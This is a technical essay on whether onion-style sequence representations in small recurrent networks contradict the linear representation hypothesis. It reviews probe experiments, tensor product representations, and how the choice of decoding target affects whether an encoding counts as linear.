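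The linear probe's score of 0.01 must count whole sequences, since guessing single tokens at random would score about 0.03 (one in 30). A probe could score this low while getting most tokens right. With 60% of tokens right and independent errors, it would reproduce a nine-token sequence only 1% of the time. The test set also has no sequences of one or two tokens, which would be easier to reproduce, because it contains only unseen sequences and a million training sequences would have included every possible sequence that short.

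A linear probe can probably read the first token easily. In an onion representation the first token has the largest scale, and in the toy model a linear layer always finds it. The GRU's output layer is also linear, so the first token must be linearly decodable from the hidden state when the network outputs it, just after the state that the probes read. A linear probe could therefore get the first token right almost every time and still score close to zero. Accuracy by position would show where the linear probe starts to fail, but Csordás and colleagues don't report it.

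Feedback makes it much easier to learn to decode an onion representation, but it is not strictly necessary. The GRU probe without feedback recovered a quarter of the whole sequences at size 64 and 86% at size 128, where the linear probe recovered 31%. The paper's conclusion that a decoder without feedback cannot read an onion representation at all is therefore too strong.

### What the networks without feedback rule out

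The networks trained without feedback are the best control in the study. At size 64 they solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from their hidden states. Swaps of pairs worked 95% of the time, but swaps of single positions worked only 37% of the time. Linear methods can therefore succeed on a hidden state of 64 numbers, so their failure on the networks with feedback reflects a difference in what those networks learned.

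The control also shows that the repeat task does not force a network of this size to use a nonlinear code. The two sets of networks differed in whether they had feedback. Those without it also had only 64 numbers in which to store the sequences, but they used a mostly linear code and reached 100% accuracy, compared with 97% for the networks with feedback. This weakens the explanation that small networks learn onion representations because they lack room for enough directions (Csordás and colleagues put the number needed at 300, but it should be 270). A shortage of directions may still make the onion representation easier to learn.

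At size 48, a lack of room is a more plausible explanation. The five networks without feedback averaged 88% on the task, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, while the networks with feedback averaged 95%. The control is also less useful at this size, because a linear probe recovered only 31% of the sequences and no edit worked more than 24% of the time. The paper's appendix describes the pair swaps as successful at every size in these networks, but its table lists a success rate of 18% at size 48.

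The onion probe does not distinguish the two sets of networks. At size 64 it scored 0.96 on those trained without feedback, almost the same as on those trained with it, so a high score doesn't mean a network uses an onion representation. The onion edit separates them better, working 41% of the time on networks trained without feedback and 87% of the time on those trained with it. This difference disappears in large networks, where the edit works more than 90% of the time on both.

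### A spiral in a network that repeats words

Csordás and colleagues presented their results in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language networks. There seems to be no independent replication of the GRU experiments, but Momeni and colleagues have tested the idea on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), another kind of gated recurrent network. An LSTM has two state vectors, the hidden state and the cell state, and each has 128 numbers in the network they tested. That network had already learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, phoneme by phoneme, and could also repeat 97% of unfamiliar but English-sounding words.

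Momeni and colleagues measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state. The changes were largest for the first phoneme and shrank with each later one. In three untrained networks of the same design, the size of the changes stayed flat, so training had produced the shrinking. Each change is a vector, and its direction varied with position more than an onion representation allows. A phoneme's vectors were similar at neighbouring positions but almost perpendicular at distant ones. The researchers therefore proposed a spiral, in which a phoneme's vector shrinks and rotates from one position to the next.

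To test this, they edited one phoneme at a time and checked whether the network produced exactly the intended word. Some edits turned real words into invented ones, and others did the reverse:

| Edit | Real word to invented word | Invented word to real word |
|---|---|---|
| Swap, one subspace per position | 0.000 | 0.102 |
| Swap, one subspace per pair | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Onion | 0.631 | 0.901 |
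| Spiral | 0.723 | 0.927 |

These results support part of the GRU findings. The single-position swaps failed here even though each changed only one phoneme, so the low scores do not depend on changing half the sequence. The swaps failed less often when both words were real, working 57% of the time, compared with 99% for the onion edit. Familiar words may be easier to produce from an imperfect state. Consistent with this, the spiral edit's accuracy on invented words rose from 72% to 87% after the researchers excluded words with three-phoneme combinations that never occurred in training.

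The evidence for an exponential scale is weaker in this network. On invented words, a scale that changes in equal steps did as well as the onion formula (66% versus 65%). In the GRUs, fixing the scale to equal steps reduced accuracy from 87% to 21%. The two experiments differ in architecture, size and data, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

The spiral formula's advantage probably comes from its rotation. The formula has fewer parameters than the onion formula, and adding a rotation to a purely decaying scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%. Adding the same rotation to the onion formula reduced accuracy from 65% to 62%, perhaps because that formula already lets directions drift. These results come from a single trained network, so it is unclear whether the small GRUs also rotate their token vectors.

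### Other recurrent networks and transformers

Other studies of recurrent networks that recall sequences have found different codes. *Brain-like slot representation for sequence working memory in recurrent neural networks* reports that some networks stored each item in a separate subspace and could handle sequences of new lengths, while others stored items in subspaces that changed over time and failed on new lengths. In *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recall a series of items after a delay and found that the arrangement of directions depends on the data, the demands of the task and the number of dimensions. Neither study repeats the onion experiment, but both make it unlikely that every recurrent network stores sequences in the same way.

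Csordás and colleagues expect that onion representations could also arise in transformers and in state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, but they tested neither. They argue that large language models may also need to compress, because they track an enormous number of features in hidden states of limited size. A transformer has less need for this particular code because it keeps separate vectors for earlier tokens. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation (2026)* examined how certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens in a transformer, mark a token's position. The heads encoded position as coordinates along fixed axes, and the size of the vectors they wrote was only weakly related to it. This result does not cover how a transformer stores a list of tokens, so it leaves open whether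 transformers ever learn an onion representation.

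## Is the encoding nonlinear if the state is a sum of vectors?

Csordás and colleagues present onion representations as a counterexample to the strong form of the LRH, but one can object that the hidden state in their toy model is linear and only reading the sequence back from it is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues defined a linear representation as a sum of one fixed vector for each fact stored, and the state for the sequence A, B, C, which is A + 0.4B + 0.16C, has this form.

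The onion paper contains a formula that supports the objection but doesn't prove that a trained network's state is additive. Csordás and colleagues write a hidden state as a sum of token vectors, each multiplied by its scaling factor, plus a remainder. The remainder is whatever the token vectors leave over, so the sum would be correct for any token vectors. The success of the onion edit is better evidence. The edit ignores the other tokens in the sequence and still usually worked on the smallest networks, so their states are at least roughly additive.

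### Linear in which direction?

With 30 tokens and nine positions, there are 270 possible facts of the form "token b is at position j". Let z be a list of 270 numbers, with a 1 for each fact that is true and a 0 for each that is false. The encoding is additive if

h = Az,

where the matrix A has one column for each fact. In the toy model, the column for "B at position 2" is 0.4B. The facts are linearly decodable if some matrix W and list of constants c give scores

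Wh + c

in which the right token has the highest score at every position. The first formula goes from the facts to the state, and the second goes from the state back to the facts. Garg and colleagues call the first property linear representation and the second, in a slightly stricter form, linear accessibility.

An encoding can have the first property without the second. Take the toy model's states for all sequences of two tokens drawn from A and B:

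| Sequence | Hidden state | The same state, rewritten | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, B | 1.4B | 1.4B | B |
| B, A | B + 0.4A | 1.4B + 0.4(A − B) | A |
| A, B | A + 0.4B | 1.4B + 1(A − B) | B |
| A, A | 1.4A | 1.4B + 1.4(A − B) | A |

All four states lie on one straight line in the direction A − B. Along this line, the difference between a linear probe's scores for A and B changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign at most once. The first token switches once along the line, from B to A, so a linear probe can read it. The second token switches three times, so no linear probe gets all four cases right. The same argument applies to every later position if the other tokens stay fixed.

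In the exact onion code, a larger hidden state would not make linear decoding work, because the four states lie on a line no matter how many dimensions A and B have.

The answer is less clear for a trained GRU because its scaling factor has a separate number for each channel. If the channels decay at different rates, the change from B to A at position 1 is no longer parallel to the same change at position 2. The four states then form a parallelogram, and a linear probe can read both tokens. As the rates become more similar, the parallelogram gets flatter and the probe's margin for error shrinks. The evidence against linear decoding in trained networks is therefore experimental, mainly the linear probe that recovered only 1% of whole sequences at size 64.

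### Olah's definition

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah revisited the meaning of "linear". *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims in its definition, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim more important and divides it into two conditions. The first, composition as addition, is that the network represents several features together by adding their representations. The second, intensity as scaling, is that making a feature stronger or weaker lengthens or shortens its vector without changing the direction.

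Olah also suggests a possible third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but is unsure how to formalise it and whether it belongs in the definition at all. Whether an onion representation meets the three conditions depends on what counts as a feature:

| Condition | Feature: "token B" | Feature: "token B at position 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Composition as addition | Met | Met |
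| Intensity as scaling | Not met | Met, but trivially |
| Near-linear readability | Met for presence, not for the number of copies | Not met |

If the feature is "token B", its vector should get longer when there is more of B. In the toy model, a single B at position 1 contributes 1B, while two Bs at positions 2 and 3 contribute only 0.56B. The vector's length therefore reflects where B occurs rather than how much of it there is. A probe can still detect whether B occurs at all, because B's coefficient is above zero only if it does, but the margin is tiny when B occurs only at position 9.

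If the feature is "token B at position 2", it is either present or absent, with no intermediate intensities, so it meets the second condition trivially. But multiplying its vector, 0.4B, by 2.5 gives the vector for "token B at position 1". Olah describes the scaled copies of a vector as a ray with a fixed meaning, and here the meaning changes along the ray. The third condition fails because a linear function cannot separate features that share a ray in this way.

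Csordás and colleagues quote Olah's warning that interpretability would be "back to the drawing board" if representations turned out not to be mathematically linear. The warning concerns the first two conditions. An onion representation violates those conditions if the features are tokens. If the features are pairs of a token and a position, it satisfies both conditions and is a counterexample only under the third, which Olah left open.

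Neither choice of feature is obviously right. Treating the pairs as 270 separate features makes the encoding additive, but it hides that 30 token vectors and nine scales generate all 270 columns. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about language models, arguing that they are unlikely to learn an independent vector for every combination of a word and a position. It finds that models combine the two systematically.

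### Fillers and roles

Smolensky proposed a general scheme for such combinations in 1990, long before the LRH. His tensor product representations describe a structure as a set of fillers, such as tokens, in roles, such as positions. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a table containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The sum of these tables represents the whole structure.

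Suppose the role vectors for the first two positions are (1, 0) and (0.4, 1). The sequence A, B then gives a table with two columns:

first column: A + 0.4B

second column: B

The second column is the second token's vector, and subtracting 0.4 times that column from the first leaves A. Both operations are linear and work for any two tokens. McCoy and colleagues explain that a linear procedure recovers every filler exactly if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

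The first column alone is the toy model's onion state. Without the second column, each role is a single number, 1 or 0.4. Any two nonzero numbers are multiples of each other, so the roles are no longer linearly independent and the guarantee no longer holds. Nine independent roles would need vectors of at least nine numbers each.

Smolensky also used linear independence of the vectors being added to ensure that different structures always have different sums. Smolensky considered this requirement demanding because n independent vectors need a network of at least n units. Independence is sufficient for distinct sums but not necessary. In an onion representation, most of the vectors being added are multiples of one another, but their sums still differ because the scales shrink fast enough. The network can therefore have fewer units, but linear decoding no longer works.

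The onion and spiral formulas fitted to trained networks lie between these cases. Momeni and colleagues describe both as compressed tensor product representations, with the scaling factor as the role vector. Multiplying a token's vector by the scaling factor channel by channel keeps only the diagonal of the table of products. Role vectors with many numbers can be linearly independent, but that guarantees linear decoding only from the full table.

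Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss a related scheme that makes the comparison easier. To store an ordered pair of vectors x and y, a network can multiply each by its own matrix and add the results, r = Mx + Ny. If the matrices are random rotations, the vectors for the same feature in the two places are nearly perpendicular, and a linear function can read each place separately. The codes discussed so far differ in the matrices they use:

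| Code | Matrix for each position | Can a linear probe read every position? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | The same for all positions | No, the order is lost |
| Toy onion | One shrinking number for all channels | No, only the first |
| Onion formula for GRUs | A separate scale for each channel | Only if the channels' scales differ enough |
| Spiral | A shrinking scale and a growing rotation | Only if the rotation is large enough |
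| Random rotations | Unrelated rotations | Yes, with enough dimensions |

Evidence that a network uses a tensor product representation does not show that its states are linearly decodable. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018), GRUs learned to reproduce sequences of up to six digits, a task very close to the repeat task. The researchers replaced each network's encoder with a fitted sum of tensor products. The original decoder still reproduced over 99% of the sequences when the roles specified each digit's position from both ends, and 87% when they specified only its position from the start. The 2026 study extended the method to other architectures and to large language models.

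Both studies apply a learned linear map to the sum before comparing it with the network's state. That map can turn the independent roles (1, 0) and (0.4, 1) into the numbers 1 and 0.4 by dropping the second coordinate. A network with a perfect onion representation would therefore get a perfect score. These results are good evidence that networks often encode sequences additively, but they don't show whether a linear probe could read the sequences back.

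### How many dimensions does linear decoding need?

Linear decoding usually needs more dimensions than an additive encoding does. Garg and colleagues consider a network with m possible features, of which at most k are active at once. A classical result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements, applies if the decoder can be nonlinear. The number of dimensions that suffices is then of order

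k log(m/k),

where "of order" means up to an unspecified constant factor. If the decoder has to be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of order

k² log m

suffices, and that at least a number of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k) is necessary. With a nonlinear decoder, the number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, but with a linear one it grows roughly with the square of that number. Linear accessibility is therefore a stronger hypothesis than linear representation, even for networks whose states are exact sums.

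The repeat task has m = 270 possible facts, of which at most k = 9 are true at once. With natural logarithms and constants of 1, the first formula gives 31 dimensions and the second gives 453. A hidden state of 64 dimensions falls between them, which might suggest that a network of this size has room for a nonlinear code but not a linear one.

The formulas do not support that conclusion, because the constants could move either number to the other side of 64. With the constants from the proof's construction and an allowed error of 0.5, the number of dimensions that suffices for linear decoding is more than 7,000. This is useless as an estimate here, since 270 dimensions are enough to give every fact its own. The main lower bound does not apply, because it requires an allowed error above about 3.7 for these values of k and m, and a probe must keep its error below 0.5 to tell a 1 from a 0. Another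 theorem covers features that are either present or absent, but it also leaves the constant unspecified.

The bounds also apply to a harder problem than the repeat task. They assume that a code must work for every combination of up to nine facts, including nine different tokens all at position 1. In the repeat task, each position holds at most one token, and the probe only has to score that token above the other 29.

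### Is there room for a linear code?

A linear probe can read the token at a position as long as the right token gets the highest score, so the directions for different tokens don't have to be perpendicular, or even linearly independent. Csordás and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that small networks have too few dimensions for a linear code.

Two dimensions are enough for that. The 30 tokens can be evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 12 degrees apart, and the probe can score each token by its dot product with the stored vector. The correct token then scores 1, its two neighbours score cos 12° = 0.978, and all the others score less. If each of the nine positions has its own plane, the whole sequence fits in 18 dimensions. Shorter sequences also fit if each unused position stores the zero vector and the probe has an extra answer, "empty", with a constant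 score of 0.5.

The 18 dimensions can be reduced to nine, one per position, because a linear probe can add a different constant to each token's score. Suppose the coordinate for a position stores the token's number x, from 1 to 30. The score 2bx − b² for token b is linear in x and is highest when b equals x.

These codes have small margins. On the circle, the right token scores only 0.022 higher than its nearest neighbours, so a small error in the stored vector can make a neighbour score highest. But a network with 48 dimensions can use five for each position, 45 in total. Each token's vector can then have two nonzero entries out of five, each equal to 1/√2 or −1/√2. There are 40 such vectors, more than the 30 needed, and the dot product of any two different ones is at most 0.5, so the right token scores 1 and every other token scores at most 0.5.

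In the onion code, the hidden states of two sequences that differ only in a late token are much closer together than in the circle code. In the toy model with perpendicular token vectors of length 1, they are about 0.0009 apart when only the ninth token differs. In the circle code, the states of any two different nine-token sequences are at least 0.21 apart.

Even the smallest networks had room for a linear code, so a lack of dimensions cannot by itself explain why they learned onion representations. The networks of size 64 trained without feedback are further evidence of this, since they learned mostly linear codes. A linear code may still be harder to learn. It requires a GRU to send each new token to a different part of its state, so the GRU must track the position and control groups of channels separately. For an onion representation, it can reuse the same token vectors while closing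 all its gates together. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

### Linear once the earlier tokens are known

A linear probe cannot decode the later tokens of an exact onion state directly, but each token becomes linearly decodable once the earlier tokens are known and their terms are subtracted, because its own term is then the largest one left. The encoding can therefore be called conditionally linear.

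In the one-number code h = b₁ + 0.4b₂ + 0.16b₃, the linear probes that read the second token for each value of the first differ only in their constant. A threshold at h = 1 reads the second token perfectly when the first token is +1, and a threshold at h = −1 does so when the first token is −1. A single linear probe can replace both if it also receives b₁ as an input, because the sign of h − b₁ is always the second token. The third token is the sign of h − b₁ − 0.4b₂.

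The only nonlinear step in peeling is therefore choosing one token before each subtraction. If a decoder instead subtracted a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, the steps would reduce to a single linear map, which cannot recover the second token.

The Othello board under the labels "black" and "white" is also conditionally linear, given whose turn it is. But a change of turn reverses the probe's weights, so a single linear probe cannot account for the turn by taking it as an extra input. In an onion representation, the earlier tokens only shift the score, so the probe can account for them by adding terms to its sum.

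The toy model's perfect accuracy with a linear output layer is direct evidence of conditional linearity. The evidence is weaker for trained GRUs. The onion probe used a nonlinear classifier, and the GRU's linear output layer reads each token only after a nonlinear update, which may do more than subtract the earlier tokens. Retraining the onion probe with a linear classifier would test conditional linearity in GRUs directly, but Csordás and colleagues report no such experiment.

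## Could another choice of target make the encoding linear?

Csordás and colleagues looked for linear subspaces encoding single tokens or pairs of neighbouring tokens, and found none for either target in the smallest networks. A third target might still work for onion representations, since a single change of labels removed the nonlinearity in the Othello case. Whether one does depends on which targets we allow, because some targets make every encoding linear.

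### A definition of survival

Let s be the underlying state, here a sequence of tokens, and let h(s) be the hidden state that stores it. A reparameterization of the target is a list of variables, each computed from s, that together identify s. For example, if s has three tokens and there are only two possible tokens, one such list is the first token, the second token, and the third token. Another is the first token, whether the second matches the first, and whether the third matches the second.

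An encoding survives a family of reparameterizations if every list of variables in the family includes at least one that can't be linearly decoded from h(s). A claim that an encoding survives is therefore incomplete without the family. Othello-GPT's encoding of the discs does not survive a family that includes "mine or yours", but it might survive a smaller family that excludes it.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) similarly argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that anyone who calls a representation linear has to say which changes to the hidden state are only changes of description. Suppose we replace the hidden state h with Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a constant vector. This can change lengths and angles, but a linear probe can undo it by adjusting its weights and constants, so a target that was not linearly decodable remains so.

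Such a change mostly preserves the structure of an onion representation. If a token's vector appears at scales 1 and 0.4, the two copies stay parallel and keep their ratio. But the change can alter which of two different tokens has the longer vector, so we can safely compare magnitudes only between copies of the same token. Yao and colleagues point out that the more changes we treat as mere redescription, the fewer properties we can attribute to the representation, and this trade-off applies to targets as well.

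### Targets that make everything linear

For the earlier one-number code, h = b₁ + 0.4b₂ + 0.16b₃, the target could be h itself. Its value is different for each of the eight sequences, and a linear probe can read it perfectly using the identity map. If the family of targets includes h, then at least one target in the family makes the code linear.

A similar target exists for any network that gives different inputs different hidden states. Let the target be which input the network received, out of a finite list, and let hₖ be the hidden state for input k. A probe can give input k the score

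2hₖ·h − |hₖ|².

This is linear in h, and it is highest for the stored state nearest to h, which is the right one. With no restriction on targets, then, no encoding survives, whatever its shape. Elhage and colleagues concede something close to this when they remark that even deliberately constructed nonlinear codes "can be seen as linear representations with more exotic features". (Unrestricted freedom on the other side is just as damaging, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) illustrates with nonlinear alignment maps, which match hidden states to an algorithm's variables almost perfectly throughout training.)

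Banning single all-purpose variables is not enough. The answers to seven yes/no questions, one for each gap between the eight values of h ("is h above −1.4?", "is h above −1?" and so on), also identify the sequence, and a linear probe can recover each answer. The answers are not independent, since a yes at one threshold implies a yes at every lower one, so only eight of the 128 combinations can occur.

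A less contrived target, the set of positions where each token occurs, makes the 30-token toy model's encoding linear. If the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers gives token B's coefficient, which is the sum of the scales at B's positions. For example, a coefficient of 0.56 means that B occurs at positions 2 and 3. When γ is below 0.5, different sets of positions always have different sums, so a linear probe can pick the right one of the 512 possible sets. The 30 sets, one for each token, together identify the sequence.

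This target takes one line to state and requires no knowledge of the network. However, each answer combines nine yes/no facts, such as "B is at position 2", and a linear probe cannot read most of them individually. The margins are also tiny, because two sets that differ only in position 9 have sums 0.00066 apart. Whether a natural target makes the toy model's code linear depends on whether we count variables that combine facts in this way as natural.

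### A proof for the one-number code

For three tokens stored in one number, we can prove that the encoding stays nonlinear if we require the target to be three yes/no variables that together identify the sequence. Three yes/no variables have only eight combinations of answers and there are eight sequences, so each combination must correspond to exactly one sequence.

Eight points on a line have seven gaps between them, and a probe with its threshold in any gap gives two labellings, one for each choice of which side means yes. A threshold beyond the ends gives all eight points the same answer, which adds "all yes" and "all no". A linear probe can therefore produce

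7 × 2 + 2 = 16

of the 2⁸ = 256 possible yes/no labellings of the eight points.

Since the three variables use each combination of answers exactly once, each variable is "yes" for four sequences and "no" for the other four. Only two of the 16 labellings split the points evenly, the sign of h and its opposite, which both put the threshold in the middle gap, between −0.44 and 0.44. If two of the three variables were linearly decodable, they would therefore be identical or exact opposites, and the third would have to distinguish four sequences with a single yes/no answer, which is impossible. So at most one of the three can be linearly decodable.

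There are 40,320 ways to assign the eight sequences to the eight combinations of answers. One variable is linearly decodable in 3,456 of them, and none is in the rest. No assignment makes more variables linearly decodable than the original description of the sequence as first, second and third token, where the first token is linearly decodable because it is the sign of h.

The proof uses only the fact that the eight states are different points on a line. It would work for any other spacing, so the result applies to one-dimensional codes in general, not just onion representations. It also covers toy models of any dimension if all sequences have the same length and use only two tokens, because their states also lie on a line.

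The counting argument does not cover a GRU with a 64-dimensional hidden state, because a linear probe can produce more labellings when it has more dimensions. For eight points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), it can produce 16 labellings in one dimension, 58 in two, 128 in three, and all 256 in seven. Two dimensions are too few for three yes/no variables that occur in all eight combinations, because three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. Three dimensions are enough, and in general n such variables need at least n dimensions. Forty-five yes/no variables are enough to give every nine-token sequence in the repeat task its own combination of answers, so counting cannot rule out a linear reparameterization even at size 48. For the trained networks, the evidence that the encoding stays nonlinear under other targets comes from the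 targets that researchers have tried.

### What makes a target natural?

A family of natural targets should include "mine or yours" and exclude "h itself". Four criteria seem reasonable: we can define the target without looking at the network, its definition is short, we can change each variable without changing the others, and the network's computation uses the variables. In the table below, "the sequence read as a number" means its rank when all sequences are in dictionary order, with −1 before +1. In the one-number code, sorting the sequences by h gives the same order.

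| Criterion | "Mine or yours" | Adjacent pairs | The sequence read as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable without the network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short to state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separately changeable | Yes, square by square | No, neighbouring pairs share a token | Only because there is nothing else to change |
| Used by the computation | Yes | Apparently at middle sizes, not at the smallest | Only trivially |

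Two of the criteria, that a target be defined without looking at the network and that its definition be short, exclude less than one might expect. Nanda found "mine or yours" by inspecting a neuron, but anyone could have defined it from the rules of the game, so it still meets the first criterion. Dictionary rank can also be defined without looking at the network, and its definition is short, so neither criterion excludes it.

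The length of a definition also depends on the vocabulary we start with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in 1955 with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. "Grue" looks artificial to us because we need a date to define it, but speakers who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Similarly, we can define "mine" from "black" and whose turn it is, or "black" from "mine" and whose turn it is.

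Researchers who study causal models have run into the same problem. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that there is no single correct set. In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. Eberhardt then asks how far interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help us choose between sets of variables.

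Reading the sequence as a single number fails the criterion of separate changeability. In the one-number code, moving from the third-lowest value of h to the fourth changes only the last token. Moving from the fourth to the fifth changes all three, from −1, +1, +1 to +1, −1, −1, like the carry when a counter goes from 099 to 100. Raising the number by one step therefore has no consistent effect on the tokens. The usual example in causal inference is total cholesterol, which has no single effect on heart disease because raising it can mean raising either the harmful kind or the protective kind. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, calls an intervention well-defined only if the effect of interest is itself well-defined and the intervention is a suitable way to identify it. Although total cholesterol discards the difference between the two kinds and the number preserves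 every token, the remedy in both cases is to split the variable into parts that we can change separately.

However, the criterion is strict enough that it also counts against adjacent pairs, which Csordás and colleagues treated as a serious hypothesis. A nine-token sequence has eight pairs with 900 possible values each, but the second token of each pair has to be the first token of the next, so only about one in 22 billion combinations is consistent. The list of positions for each token fails for a similar reason, because two tokens cannot occupy the same position. A researcher who accepts pairs as a natural target needs another reason to reject lists of positions, and the toy model's code is linear with respect to those lists.

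The way the computation uses the encoding might give a reason to prefer one target, but it supports more than one choice. The toy model's output layer compares the tokens' coefficients, so in one sense the computation uses the quantities that encode the lists of positions. But at each step it extracts a single token, never a whole list. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on how several sciences use the concept of representation, observes that calling a format "usable" always involves assumptions about what the user of the representation can do. Neuroscientists often use linear decoding to approximate what the next brain area can read. The paper argues that this can be too restrictive, since single neurons can compute nonlinear functions, or not restrictive enough, since real connections are sparse. The "user" of an onion representation is a recurrent network that receives its own outputs,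 and the token at each position is readily available to it even though no linear probe can read that token from the state.

The objection that naturalness is a human standard, to which a network need not conform, is fair for brevity but weaker for the other criteria. Whether we can change one token without changing another depends on the task, and whether an edit has the predicted effect depends on the network. We still have to decide how much weight to give each criterion. The defensible claim is that no target in a stated family makes the encoding linear. Readers who would choose a different family can then see what they would have to test.

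### Letting a program find the description

If human intuitions about targets are unreliable, we can search for the description automatically instead. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues did this in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019). They studied a GRU trained on SCAN, a task that involves turning commands such as "jump opposite left" into a series of actions. The GRU had a hidden state of 100 numbers and got 98.5% of the test commands right.

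The researchers wanted to write the GRU's hidden states as sums of fillers in roles. They trained a second network to assign each word one of up to 50 roles, so that the resulting sum matched the GRU's state as closely as possible. Given this sum, the GRU's original decoder still produced the right actions 94.8% of the time. The researchers also tried six hand-designed sets of roles. The best, which described each word by its neighbours, reached 44.0%, and none of the others exceeded 10.7%.

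Anyone who had tried only the six would have concluded that the states were not sums of this kind. The learned roles don't meet the requirement that a target be definable without looking at the network, but Soulos and colleagues partly fixed this. They studied how the roles were assigned to the training commands and wrote an explicit procedure that predicts a word's role from the command. The procedure worked equally well on test commands. Searching for a target, writing down a rule for it, and testing the rule on new data is a reasonable way to extend the family without letting in arbitrary targets.

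Like the earlier work on tensor products, the experiment tests only whether an encoding is additive. A similar search could look for linearly decodable variables, but it would have to exclude bundling, or it would find the identity of the whole input.

### Tying each claim to a specific feature

The freedom to choose targets after seeing the results is also the main complaint in the survey by Lee and colleagues. A defender of the weak form of the LRH can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the feature in question was not one of the "some" that are linear. The survey concludes that asking whether the LRH is true is not a well-defined question. Its proposed replacement, Definition 4, requires every claim to specify a model M, a location l in the model, a feature f and a dataset D. The specification of the feature includes its possible values, the rule that labels each input, a measure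 of error and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constants b give

average error of Wh + b on D ≤ ε.

Under a separate clause, the model uses a linear representation if a specified edit to the hidden state changes the output as predicted.

The onion experiments use a GRU of size 64, trained with feedback, and random sequences of one to nine tokens. The encoding is in the GRU's state after the last input token. The survey's summary table lists the feature as "token position", which is imprecise because the networks store which token is at each position, and this is the target a linear probe fails to read.

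Whether an encoding counts as linear depends on the dataset as well as the feature. In the one-number code, no linear probe decodes the second token correctly from all eight states, but with the same model, location and feature, one does if the dataset contains only sequences that start with +1.

Definition 4 lets us test whether a given target is linearly decodable, but it puts no limit on the labelling rule, so "h itself" is as acceptable a feature as "the second token". To claim that an encoding stays nonlinear under every natural choice of target, we also need to specify the family of targets that count as natural. The definition's clause on use applies only to features that already have a linear representation. It therefore does not cover the onion edit, which changes the output of the smallest GRUs as predicted but acts on a target that a linear probe cannot read.

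### Targets that nobody seems to have tried

No published study appears to have tested the small onion GRUs with linear targets other than single tokens and adjacent pairs. Several others are easy to define. The one-number code gives a rough idea of what to expect from them. In the middle column, letters stand for the four possible pairs of tokens:

| Target | Correct answers, from lowest h to highest | Best linear probe |
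|---|---|---|
| Is the second token the same as the first? | yes, yes, no, no, no, no, yes, yes | 6 of 8 |
| Is the third token the same as the second? | yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, no, yes | 5 of 8 |
| Number of +1s | 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 7 of 8 |
| First two tokens | a, a, b, b, c, c, d, d | 8 of 8 |
| Last two tokens | a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d | 5 of 8 |

Comparing neighbouring tokens is the closest analogue of the change from "black" to "mine", but it does not help here, because the best probes for the comparison do no better than those for the second and third tokens themselves. In the repeat task, it would also lose information, since knowing only that a token differs from its neighbour leaves 29 possibilities. Using a numerical difference instead would require numbering the 30 tokens, and any numbering would be arbitrary for this task. Token counts are nearly decodable in the one-number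 code, but they ignore order, so they cannot identify a sequence without other variables.

Comparing the first two tokens with the last two is more useful. In an onion representation, sequences with the same beginning have similar hidden states, while sequences with the same ending can have very different ones. A linear probe should therefore decode the first two tokens much more easily than the last two. If the network had a separate subspace for each position, the probe should decode both pairs well. Each pair has 900 possible values, and the million training sequences contain roughly a thousand examples of each value, so the test looks practical at size 64.

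Success with longer runs is less informative, because lengthening the run only makes the target easier. A linear probe that can read two variables separately can also read them as one combined variable by adding their scores, but the reverse can fail, as with the number h. Once the run is the whole sequence, success is guaranteed. Swaps also become less informative with longer runs, because changing one token means replacing a larger share of the runs. Changing the middle token of a nine-token sequence replaces two of its eight pairs, three of its seven triples, and all five of its runs of five.

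The lists of positions are the most important omission, because they make the toy model linear. A researcher could fit one linear function for each token to predict the sum of the scales at its positions, and check whether the predictions are accurate enough to recover those positions. If they are, the trained GRUs have a one-sentence linear description, like the toy model. If they aren't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the GRUs' token vectors may overlap, and because each later update shrinks the tokens already stored, so the scale for a given position may depend on the sequence's length. Testing one length at a time would remove the second problem.

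The nearest precedent is the 2018 study by McCoy and colleagues, whose GRUs had 60 numbers in their hidden state. The researchers compared six descriptions of where each digit belongs in a sequence. Position from the start and position from both ends fitted well. The other four fitted poorly: position from the end alone gave 11% accuracy, the digit's neighbours 28%, its place in a tree 25%, and digit counts without order 0%. Scales that depended on length would explain why both ends fitted better than the start alone, since the two positions together determine length, but the study did not test this explanation.

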